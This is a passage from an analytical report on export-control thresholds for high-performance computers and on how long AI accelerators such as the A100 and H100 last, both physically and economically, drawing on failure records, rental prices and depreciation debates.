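For this reason the team assumed that a workstation became uncontrollable about two years after its first sale. They projected a floor of 4,800 Mtops in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade, which is a doubling about every 2.3 years. If a job needs R Mtops and the floor is now F, then

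years until the floor passes the job = doubling time × log₂(R / F)

A job that needs twice the floor stays protected for 2.3 years, and one that needs ten times the floor for less than eight.

| Job | Least computing needed (Mtops) | When the floor passes it, at the projected pace |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 0.8 | Long before 1995 |
| Spotting low-flying missiles from a ship | About 7,400 | 1997 |
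| Military weather forecast with 45 km detail | Over 10,000 | 1998 or later |
| Modelling a submarine's noise in shallow water | About 21,000 | About 2000 |

On these projections, ordinary workstations passed the 7,000 limit in 1997, but the government kept the limit in place until July 1999. Goodman and colleagues had recommended annual reviews.

### Fixed needs and relative needs

Engineers usually use faster computers to study a problem in finer detail, but the original calculation still takes the same computing power, or less if someone finds a better method. If a military task has a fixed computing requirement, a machine that can do it today can do it for as long as it runs.

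Scientists designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators. According to Goodman and colleagues, people with the right expertise could design similar ones without a computer, though a personal computer would make it much easier. Workstations of about 1,400 Mtops, just under the 1994 threshold, could run fairly robust simulations of a nuclear weapon. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 Mtops and data from test explosions, without which even the fastest computers of 1995 were probably not enough.

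The same was true of the F-117A, the first American stealth aircraft, which engineers designed around 1980. Senior scientists at the manufacturer, Lockheed, estimated that a DEC VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of 0.8 Mtops, would have just met their needs. The first supercomputer threshold, in 1991, was about 240 times higher. By 1995 the fastest computers were more than 100,000 times as powerful as a VAX. Hardly anyone would have bought a VAX for new work by then, but it could still have done the F-117A calculations, much as an old AI chip can still help to train a model of a given size. Goodman and colleagues thought that advanced composite materials were a much greater obstacle than computing power for other countries that wanted stealth aircraft.

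For other military tasks, the computing power an army needs depends on what its opponent has, because the aim is to do them better or faster than the other side. American commanders wanted to collect information, decide and act before the enemy could react. Suppose one army takes twenty minutes to do this and its opponent takes thirty. If the opponent buys better computers and cuts its time to ten, the first army loses its advantage, although its own machines work as well as before.

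The value of a computer for military weather forecasting also depends partly on what the opponent has. In 1995 the American services used Cray computers of 10,625 Mtops, which could produce 36-hour forecasts at 45 km resolution. An upgrade to well over 100,000 Mtops would have allowed routine ten-day forecasts at resolutions down to 5 km. A country that acquired the older Cray could still make 36-hour forecasts, which might be good enough to choose a day for an air raid, but it could not plan as far ahead as an opponent with the newer machine.

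The work needed to break a cipher by testing every possible key is fixed, so a computer that can do it within a day will always be able to. But the people sending the messages can switch to a longer key, and each extra binary digit doubles the work.

An export threshold that rises with the best computers can protect a lead in tasks that require more computing power than a rival has, but it gradually allows the export of computers powerful enough for every task that needs a fixed amount. Even the lead may depend less on computers than it seems. Many battle-management systems in use in 1995 ran on machines of 100–1,000 Mtops, which were easy to obtain. During the Gulf crisis, the American military's communications network could not meet its needs in late 1990, but software improvements alone had it running efficiently by the ground attack of February 1991.

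### What the auditors and critics concluded

The controls seem to have worked well during the Cold War, when there were few known cases of an adversary secretly acquiring and using a Western high-performance computer. By the 1990s they had critics on both sides, some of whom thought the rules were out of date. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which does not necessarily reflect the main panel's views, argued that advances in high-performance and ordinary computers had made fixed thresholds obsolete. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records similar complaints, including that Mtops was an outdated measure.

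GAO objected that the government kept relaxing the rules without showing that this was safe, and reported two significant limitations in the Stanford study. It also tested the argument that foreign companies would sell whatever American ones could not. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in third-tier countries, and GAO concluded that those countries could not get machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restriction. These findings weaken the claim that controls only handed business to competitors, but they do not refute Goodman and colleagues, who expected American machines to spread through dealers and second-hand sales.

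The controls also gave some countries a reason to build their own computers. India's weather bureau obtained a Cray in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian institutes were frustrated by such conditions and by the cost of foreign machines, and in 1992 they built a supercomputer, the Param 8600, from commercially available processors. They later installed Param machines in several other countries, including Russia. By 1995 Western workstations had overtaken most, if not all, such projects.

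GAO's most basic criticism, made in 1998, was that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how particular countries might use high-performance computers for defence, or how powerful a machine they would need. Without that information, officials could estimate the floor but could not tell which military jobs above it were worth protecting. Goodman, Wolcott and a new co-author, Patrick Homer, repeated their analysis that year in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They found it increasingly difficult to identify applications that strongly met all three conditions, so they judged the controls "much weaker than in the past", though still viable.

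In its report on the August 2000 threshold, GAO called the controls ineffective because they applied to single machines, and a country could link many uncontrolled ones. Linking worked better for some jobs than for others. In an earlier weather-modelling test, 16 linked workstations with a combined rating of about 640 Mtops ran four times slower than a single Cray processor rated at 500 Mtops, because the workstations had to keep exchanging data over a slow network. Searching for a cipher key needs almost no such exchange, so linked workstations do it well.

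A 1998 law required the president to justify each new threshold, partly by assessing how military uses of computers at that level would affect national security. For the rise to 190,000 Mtops, the administration argued that machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, and that other countries would sell such systems if America did not, according to IT World Canada. At the pace Goodman and colleagues had projected in 1995, the floor would have been about 29,000 Mtops by then. Ordinary computers had probably improved much faster than they expected, but the government may also have raised the threshold above the floor. GAO found that the administration's justification focused on the computers' availability, which was only part of what the law required. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again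 found that the president had not fully met the law's requirements. By 2006 the government had replaced Mtops with a new unit, weighted teraflops.

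## How long AI accelerators keep working

Customers in the 1990s replaced working high-end computers because faster ones had come out. People who expect exempt AI chips to disappear soon sometimes make the stronger claim that the chips burn out within one to three years of heavy use.

In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* (2024), Shilov quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who said that GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the A100 and H100) typically last one to two years in cloud data centres and three at most. Shilov could not verify who the architect was, but found the claim plausible because modern accelerators give off 700 watts or more. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to a screenshot that an anonymous investor had posted. It probably came from a company that pays insiders hundreds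 of dollars an hour to answer questions, which gives them a reason to sound certain.

### Interruptions, errors and replacements

Much of the dispute comes from treating interrupted jobs, memory errors and dead cards as the same thing. A fault in one chip can stop a whole training run until operators restart it from the last saved copy, but runs often stop when no chip is at fault. Notes on *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, a study of Meta's research clusters, list network links, file systems and GPU memory errors among the main causes of failed jobs.

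Memory errors rarely end a card's life. A data-centre GPU can correct one wrong bit in a stored word. It can detect two wrong bits, called a double-bit error, but can't correct them, and the job usually crashes. On GPUs older than the A100, the card's driver then stops using the page of memory where the error occurred, which Nvidia's *Dynamic Page Retirement* presents as a way to make a good board last longer. The A100 and later chips can replace a bad row of memory with a spare one, according to Nvidia.

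The legacy stock shrinks only when someone permanently removes a card. Few operators publish their removal rates, so people often estimate them from interruptions.

The best-known estimate uses figures that Meta published in 2024 about training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected events interrupted the job. GPU faults caused 148 of them, and GPU memory errors caused 72. Shilov calculated an annual failure rate of about 9%, which matches

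(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

This estimate counts every interruption as a dead card, although many GPUs work again after a restart and one bad GPU can stop a job several times before anyone removes it. It also assumes that 54 days of one run are typical of a card's whole life. It could miss some replacements too, since operators may remove a suspect card before it stops a job. Even so, the 9% figure contradicts the claim it appeared beside, because at that rate 76% of the cards would still work after three years.

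### Titan and its corroding resistors

The most detailed public record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Titan started up in late 2012 and shut down on 2 August 2019 (Wang, Oral and colleagues, *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*). In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation (one GPU-year is one GPU running for one year).

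Defects caused much of Titan's trouble. Bad solder delayed its final acceptance, as the machine completed only 92–93% of its jobs in a 14-day stress test that required 95%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once. The boards needed rework because a resistor on them corroded, which began to make GPUs fail in 2016, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research summary *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*.

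The records include more than 30,000 cards, far more than Titan could hold at once. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, studied the 19,319 that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. They counted a card as failed if it had a double-bit error or lost its connection to the rest of the computer, since on Titan both were signs of a failing resistor and often led to replacement. By that measure, 4,220 cards (22%) failed. Very few of the cards installed from 2016 onwards failed.

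The 22% figure is not the chance that a card would fail within Titan's lifetime, because Oak Ridge also removed cards that still worked. From 2016 it installed more than 10,000 new cards, over twice the number of old cards that failed. Survival analysis, a method from medical research, allows for this by counting a removed card only for the years it was in use. Suppose 100 cards start work and 10 fail in the first year. The operator then removes 40 working cards, and 5 of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. Only 15 cards have failed, but the chance of a card surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so its chance of failing is 19%.

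A GPU's position in the machine made a large difference to how long it lasted. Fans blew cold air up through three cages of GPUs in each cabinet, so the top cage was the warmest. *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same data, found that cards in the top cage were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage. Goedecke found from the survival curves that over 95% of bottom-cage cards lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% of the best-placed cards and more than 60% of the worst-placed ones were still working, which implies yearly failure rates below 1.8% and 8.5% respectively.

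Titan's GPUs had 4,220 failures in a little over 100,000 GPU-years, or about 4% a year. The rate for the older cards was somewhat higher, perhaps 5%, because the newer cards added many years of use to the total and hardly any failures. The rate was probably much lower before the resistors began to fail. Titan started with 18,688 cards, and Oak Ridge had installed only about 630 more by the end of 2015. That is roughly 1% a year, although the count misses cards that technicians repaired and put back.

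### How Titan became 30% a year

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes that computing hardware depreciates at 0.3 a year, which gives a half-life of 2.3 years in the attrition formula. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, based the rate on an average life to failure of 2.8 years on Titan. Dividing 1 by 2.8 gives about 0.36, so 0.3 is a little cautious.

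An average life of 2.8 years does not fit the failure counts. If cards had failed at the corresponding constant rate of 0.36 a year, about 12,000 of Titan's original 18,688 would have failed within three years, but its older cards had only 4,220 failures in nearly seven years.

Averaging the lifespans of only the cards that failed would give far too short a figure. In the example of 100 cards, if each failure happens halfway through the year, the 15 failed cards lasted ten months on average. But the yearly failure rate was 10%, and at that rate the average card would last about nine and a half years. Averaging the time each card spent in the machine is also misleading. On Titan, 100,000 GPU-years spread over 30,000 cards is 3.3 years each, but most of those cards still worked when Oak Ridge removed them or shut the machine down.

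Even a correct failure rate from Titan might not apply to an A100 or H100. The resistor fault affected one group of boards and was rare even among the replacement cards in the same machine. Newer chips can repair their memory in ways that Titan's could not, and many have liquid cooling, but they also use much more power. The parts of Titan's record most likely to apply to other machines are the effect of heat and the risk that a whole batch shares a defect.

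A rate of 0.3 could still be reasonable in an economic model if it stands for the value that hardware loses as better chips arrive, but it isn't the rate at which GPUs break.

### Summit's V100s

Titan's successor, Summit, had 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024) analyzes Summit's error logs from January 2020 to May 2022. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues matched each error to a card's serial number because technicians sometimes moved cards between computers.

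Only 112 cards had double-bit errors, 295 in total. That is 0.4% of all cards, or under 0.2% a year. On the 33 cards with more than one, the next error typically came within a day, and Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of these cards. Double-bit errors did not become more frequent over the period, so the memory showed no sign of wearing out.

The logs also contain 35,791 failed attempts to stop using a bad page of memory. One card produced 73% of them during a single job, so raw error counts can be almost useless for estimating how many cards died. But Oles and colleagues did not count replacements for other reasons, such as broken connections or power faults, so total attrition on Summit must have been higher than the memory errors suggest.

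Double-bit errors were more common on cards that had been used more heavily over their lives and on those whose power use fluctuated sharply near the design limit. High temperatures had no significant effect. Heavy AI use could therefore shorten the lives of cards somewhat, even with good cooling.

### Errors on the Delta cluster

Delta, at the University of Illinois, has 1,168 GPUs of more recent types. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) recorded 63,253 errors over 855 days on Delta's 848 A100s and A40s (a less powerful chip of the same generation). That is about 32 errors per card per year, so most of them can't have killed a card. One GPU produced 99% of the most common type of error, which made up 61% of the total.

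Most faults needed only a reset or a reboot, and the average repair took 0.3 hours. Cui and colleagues did not count replacements, but the cards with serious faults give a rough upper limit. Six had double-bit errors, four ran out of ways to replace bad memory, and four had memory errors that the chip could not contain. In another 31 cases, a GPU lost its connection to the computer, often because of a loose contact. If each case involved a different card and operators replaced them all, Delta would have lost 45 of its 848 cards, or 2.3% a year. The true number is probably lower, unless many cards also needed replacing for other faults.

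Delta's 320 H100s were new and busy only about 20% of the time. Together they had ten double-bit errors and five failures to replace a bad row of memory. Cui and colleagues found this pattern unusual and recommended further monitoring, but the data are too limited to estimate how long H100s last.

Errors that don't destroy a card still reduce what a cluster can do. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs, each with a 1% chance of failing every hour. The job needed 160 spare GPUs if each recovery took 40 minutes, and 40 spares if it took five minutes. An ageing cluster may therefore become poorly suited to one very large training run but remain useful for many small jobs.

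### How long owners keep them running

Jean Zay, a French public supercomputing centre, uses GPUs intensively for five to six years and then gives them lighter work for several more, according to Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. During the intensive years the GPUs are busy 85–94% of the time. The Alphabet architect predicted a life of at most three years at 60–70% utilisation, although the two utilisation figures may measure different things. Léobet and colleagues assume that the centre's H100s will last ten years, but the centre installed them only in 2024.

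Commercial clouds have offered some GPUs for even longer. *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, scheduled its machines with K80, P100 and P40 chips for retirement in August and September 2023, and its V100 machines for September 2025.

| Chip | Years from launch to Azure's retirement date |
|---|---|
| K80, P100 and P40 | 7–9 |
| V100 | About 7.5 |

The average card was younger than these figures when it retired, because Azure would have bought many of the cards after the launch. The dates also don't show how many cards had already failed, because a cloud company can shrink a service as its cards fail and keep renting out the rest. Some of the retired cards may have gone to new owners.

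Goedecke reports that the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. The oldest A100s were then almost six years old. Goedecke notes that AWS could have been replacing failed A100s with unused ones it had in stock. Technicians can also swap a dead GPU without retiring the server, so the failure rate could be fairly high even if the statement is true. Google has said that some of its own AI chips, called TPUs, were still fully used after eight years.

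### Spare parts and software

Most AI servers hold eight GPUs, and a failed GPU matters much less if the owner can replace it. If 2% of GPUs fail each year, 90% still work after five years, but only 45% of servers still have all eight original GPUs working. An owner who can move GPUs between servers can rebuild full machines from the damaged ones and lose only about a tenth of the fleet. Owners of old chillers similarly refill them with refrigerant from scrapped ones, though chillers need refills far more often than servers need replacement GPUs.

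Some parts are much harder to replace than others. On a chip like the A100 or H100, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so if a memory stack fails, the owner usually has to replace the whole module. Resistors, fans, power supplies and connectors are easier to fix. Once the manufacturer stops making a module, spares have to come from stockpiles or from machines that other owners have retired. An embargo can cut off official parts and repairs sooner.

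Software support can run out while the hardware still works. Programs for Nvidia chips depend on CUDA, the company's programming toolkit. CUDA 13, released in 2025, dropped support for the P100 and V100, eight to nine years after their launch. Owners can keep using older versions, so older AI models still run. But new models and tools are increasingly built for newer versions, and eventually nobody fixes security flaws in the old ones. These limits will affect owners who rent out GPUs to the public sooner than those who run the same private program for years.

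### A range for failure alone

The data support a yearly attrition rate of about 1–5% from failure alone during a card's first six years or so. Data from Titan's first three years and from its best-placed cards suggest a rate of 1–2%. The upper limit for Delta is near the middle of the range, and the rate for Titan's older cards, which had corroding resistors, is near the top.

| Yearly failure rate | Basis | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years |
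|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Titan before the resistor fault | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | Titan's older cards, including the fault | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | Every Llama 3 GPU interruption counted as a dead card | 76% | 58% |
| 30% | GATE | 41% | 17% |

If every card lasted one to three years, none would be left after three.

These rates may not hold much beyond the sixth year, when wear could speed up failures. Even before then, new clusters often contain defective cards that fail early, and a defect shared by many cards can appear years later.

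The upper end is also less certain for H100s and later chips, which run hotter than any chip in Titan or Summit. No operator has published a replacement rate for them over several years, and until one does, 9% is a reasonable pessimistic case.

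## How long AI accelerators stay worth running

Owners often retire chips that still work, either because a chip no longer earns more than it costs to run or because a newer one would earn more from the same limited resource, which is usually electricity rather than floor space.

### The cash-cost rule

Where an owner has space and power to spare, a chip stays worth running while

R > C

where R is its hourly rent and C is the cash cost of running it for an hour, mainly electricity and hosting. The purchase price plays no part, because switching the chip off does not bring the money back.

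Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, made up of $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation (space and cooling in someone else's data centre). In September 2026, six years after the chip's launch, A100s rented for $1.02–1.58 an hour, about three times that cost.

Zeoli uses the same $0.40 for an H100, but $0.70 is a safer figure because hosts usually charge by power, and Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the A100 at 400. In mid-October, customers of specialised GPU clouds were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That is almost four times the $0.70 cost.

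Idle hours narrow the margin, because the owner pays for hosting whether or not anyone rents the chip. An A100 rented only half the time costs about $0.77 per rented hour, which even the lowest of those rents covers.

### The power rule

Many data centres can't get more electricity, so every old chip uses power that a new one could use. If hosting costs are proportional to power, they are the same per watt for both chips and drop out of the comparison. The owner keeps the old chip while

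R(old) / W(old) > (R(new) − K) / W(new)

where W is the power a chip needs, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and K is the new chip's purchase price divided by the hours it will earn rent. The old chip has no K because its owner has already paid for it, although any resale value would help pay for the replacement.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the GB300, followed the H100's Hopper generation. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300s, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. If a B200 needs the same and an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts (twice its rated power), two B200s use as much electricity as three H100s.

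Two sets of rental prices differ, mainly on the B200. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 at $2.82 an hour and a B200 at $3.68 in about April 2026. The Russian report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites August figures from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices, of close to $3 for H100s and $5.50–5.80 for B200s.

| Hourly income from 4.2 kilowatts | About April 2026 | August 2026 |
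|---|---|---|
| Three H100s | $8.46 | $9.00 |
| Two B200s | $7.36 | $11.30 |

On the April figures, swapping H100s for B200s would have cut the owner's income even if the new chips had been free. On the August figures, the swap brings in an extra $1.15 an hour for each new chip, or about $7,000 a year if customers rent it 70% of the time. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. If a B200 costs the same, the swap takes almost six years to pay for itself, before interest. Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the two firms' methods, so it isn't clear from the rents whether H100s pass the power rule, but the margin is narrow either way.

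The A100 is easier to displace. If each one needs 0.8 kilowatts, the same power runs five, which together earn about $6.50 an hour at $1.30 each. Replacing them with B200s at August rents would pay for itself in less than three years.

A chip that fails the power rule in one data centre can still pass the cash-cost rule in another. Bitcoin miners ship old machines in containers to places with cheap electricity. DSHR's Blog (2026) notes that nobody has yet done the same with Nvidia's racks, which need much more careful cooling and housing. Even so, the cash-cost rule matters more for how long an exemption lasts. It determines whether anyone still runs an old chip, while the power rule mostly determines who runs it, and the exemption covers the chip in either place.

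### The case for a short life

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of overstating how long their chips last. The companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts, but he thought two or three was more accurate. He estimated that they would understate depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He calculated that this would inflate Oracle's 2028 profit by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’* (2026).

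Burry took his two-to-three-year lifespan from Nvidia's product cycle, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*. But how often a company releases a new model doesn't determine how long people keep the old one. Toyota has released new models every year for decades, yet a used Camry keeps some of its value for a long time.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made a similar case that October in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, which put the chips' useful life at one to three years. For evidence of wear, he relied on the unnamed Alphabet architect, whose claim does not fit the failure records. He also argued that newer chips make older ones obsolete, since a Blackwell chip runs trained models four to five times faster than an H100.

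Kshirsagar's main concern was competition. If Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that really lasts three years, replacing one year's purchases costs about $13 billion a year, but accounts that assume a six-year life show about half that. He argued that this lets big companies sell AI services too cheaply while customers are choosing a supplier, and he invited corrections.

Nvidia replied that old chips find new buyers. In December 2025 Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, also by Kshirsagar, questioned whether there were enough of them. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and the market for used chips was much smaller. He compared the risk to Tesla's price cuts, after which the value of its used cars fell by 25–30% a year. A buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the potential buyers are largely the same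 companies that want to sell. This is a good reason to expect low resale prices, but a weaker reason to expect owners to retire their chips, because an owner who can't sell a chip can keep using it.

Kshirsagar also wrote that rents, then $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, had fallen to operating costs plus a small margin. By Zeoli's estimate, the A100 was earning more than three times its cash cost. Kshirsagar would be right only if running an A100 cost more than $1 an hour.

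His strongest argument is the power rule. He cited a Silicon Data index on which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as older ones, and concluded that H100s would become untenable in data centres short of power. If customers valued that efficiency in full, a B200 would earn many times as much per kilowatt as an H100, but in August it earned about 26% more. One reason is that the advantage depends on the job. SemiAnalysis found that the newest systems are best at running some large models, but H100s can still be the cheapest way to train.

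In April 2026, Fortune reported an estimate by Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). Brightman calculated that an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. He concluded that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, though it can run for much longer.

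Brightman counts the purchase price and the cost of capital among each year's costs, while the cash-cost rule leaves both out. If the yearly share of the price is $8,000, a chip that loses $4,400 a year on his measure still brings in at least $3,600 more than it costs to run, so its owner would lose money by switching it off. His calculation is useful to an investor deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner doesn't need it to decide whether to keep one running.

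Burry's argument has the same limit, since it concerns reported profits. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) points out that older chips could keep earning money even if he is right.

### What rents did

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, according to Zeoli. SemiAnalysis has since tracked an index that combines posted prices with surveys of contracts, as well as the range of the middle half of prices for one-year contracts.

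| Period | Combined index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| January–March 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The index dropped 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while the middle of the contract price range dropped 43%, to $1.70. Customers rent most GPUs on contracts of six months or more, so the contract price better reflects what owners earned.

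Contract rents then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The index hardly moved, because cloud companies seldom change posted prices and instead run out of chips when demand rises. By February nobody could rent an H100 by the hour without a contract. SemiAnalysis attributed the shortage partly to demand for AI coding tools and image generators. Memory prices had also risen sharply, so server makers raised their prices and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran into 2028.

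Rents kept rising after March. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reported that since January rents had risen 160% for the H200 (a later Hopper chip), 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even A100s cost more to rent than at the start of the year, Asianet Newsable reported. Rents for every model it tracked were 9–143% higher than if they had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years. According to Zeoli, the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August that runs to 2029, when the model will be nine years old.

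Owners receive less than the advertised prices. In the week when H100 customers were paying $2.74, EconoTimes found a median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings.

The market for newer chips weakened in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, drawing on reporting by The Information, quotes an executive as saying that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks. Another executive had just leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at up to 20% below October's level. Hourly B200 rents fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, before a small rebound. At one trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% to buy. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which rents out computing power, cut its Blackwell prices by as much as 35%.

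These reports concern Blackwell chips, and at the end of the month the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026) still described H100 rents as up over the year. Under the power rule, cheaper Blackwell chips can even strengthen the case for keeping H100s running. If B200 rents fell 30% from August's level and H100s stayed at $2.74, three H100s would again earn more than two B200s. H100 rents would probably soon fall too, since some customers would switch to the cheaper new chips.

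### Who profits from each view

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". In October 2026, the month before he resigned, he told a conference in Berlin that software updates and growing demand had stretched the service life of Nvidia's chips from about four years to eight or more, according to a Russian report titled *Nvidia*. Both statements helped Nvidia, since the first gave customers a reason to buy the new generation and the second reassured them and their lenders that an expensive chip would pay for itself.

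His reasons have some independent support. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro found that newer software makes an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The firm also argued that a company answering chatbot queries can often use a larger number of old chips instead of new ones.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in October 2026 that the value of an H100 was "higher than it was last year" because computing power was still scarce. He expected Meta to keep using chips after it had written them off. The newsletter writer Patrick Feeley says Zuckerberg made the remark almost in passing, while explaining why Meta owns its data centres. His claim is consistent with the contract rents, but Meta reports higher profits if people accept that its chips last.

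Burry stands to profit if the opposite view prevails. In October he held options that pay out if Nvidia's shares fall, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He had also bet against Oracle and the GPU cloud company Nebius.

Even the price data come from companies with a financial interest in the market. SemiAnalysis sells market data and arranges rentals. The price rises that a16z reported are based on data from Ornn, a start-up that plans to sell financial products tied to GPU prices and in which a16z's crypto arm has invested (a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*). Signed contracts are better evidence than forecasts from either side, because whoever agreed to rent A100s until 2029 will lose money if the chips become useless before then.

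### Why accounting lives prove little

On 1 January 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. In the same month Meta lengthened the accounting life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. Microsoft and Alphabet had changed the accounting life of some types of server to between four and six years.

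These choices change reported costs by large amounts but don't affect how well the chips work. Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income, according to Feeley. Amazon's added $889 million in costs in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dr. Web.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that a company is supposed to depreciate equipment over the period it expects to use it, so a chip's accounting life is a forecast by managers. Managers have a reason to choose a long life, because investors reward the higher reported profits it produces. Tax rules can encourage a shorter one, since a company that deducts the cost sooner pays less tax in the early years. *On GPU Depreciation* argues that data-centre companies therefore tend to choose whichever schedule suits their finances. The same chip can have different lives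 in a company's tax return and its annual report.

Rajgopal adds that replacing chips quickly does not prove that the old ones have lost their value. An old chip that still works does not prove that the accounts are right either, because the dispute is about how profits should be spread over time.

In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 earned $32,500 after cash costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it repaid its price in about 17 months. Straight-line depreciation over six years charges $6,667 a year, which is 21% of the cash earned in the first year and 56% of that earned in the sixth. Burry can therefore be right that current profits look too good, even if the chip runs for six years or longer.

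Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* (2026) cites an estimate that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $21 billion charged as depreciation. Most of the chips earning that money were new, so these totals don't settle how long an accelerator stays worth running. Lenders usually want loans secured on GPUs repaid within three to five years. They lose money if they overestimate how long a chip will last, which gives them reason to be cautious, so that range is better read as a minimum.

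### What would last if supply caught up

In October 2026, Burry responded to the rising rents by writing that a chip that earns more than it costs is a sign of scarcity, caused by shortages of memory and power. He expected rents to fall once memory became plentiful and Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, arrived in volume. He also criticised an Nvidia chart that showed old systems keeping much of their value, saying it was based on a model of future rents over an assumed eight-year life, not on the prices of used chips.

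He is right that the rise since October 2025 is weak evidence of durability. But H100s met the cash-cost rule before the shortage began. In the months up to October 2025, cloud companies had plenty of GPUs and competed on price, yet a one-year contract still paid $1.70 an hour, more than twice the higher estimate of cash cost. A return to those conditions would hurt anyone who had bought chips at a high price, but owners would still have no reason to switch them off.

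A glut could push rents lower than that. If rents fall by a share f each year, the time until they reach the cash cost is

years = ln(R / C) / −ln(1 − f)

The table uses a cash cost of $0.40 for the A100 and $0.70 for the H100, and compares three rates of decline in rents. A100 rents have fallen by an average of 18% a year since 2020, and SemiAnalysis' combined index for the H100 fell by about 35% a year between late 2023 and October 2025. The 60% rate is a pessimistic case.

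| Yearly fall in rent | A100, from $1.30 | H100, from $2.74 | H100, if it first drops to $1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 5.9 years | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 35% | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 60% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

If prices fell 35% a year, they would reach the cash cost of running A100s in the middle of 2029 and H100s around the end of that year. Most of these chips would become uneconomic within about eighteen months only if prices fell much faster than they did before October 2025. Failures would remove few of them in the meantime. Zeoli reports that technicians on the Delta cluster physically replaced only six cards, an annual rate below 1%, although its H100s had been running for just 146 days.

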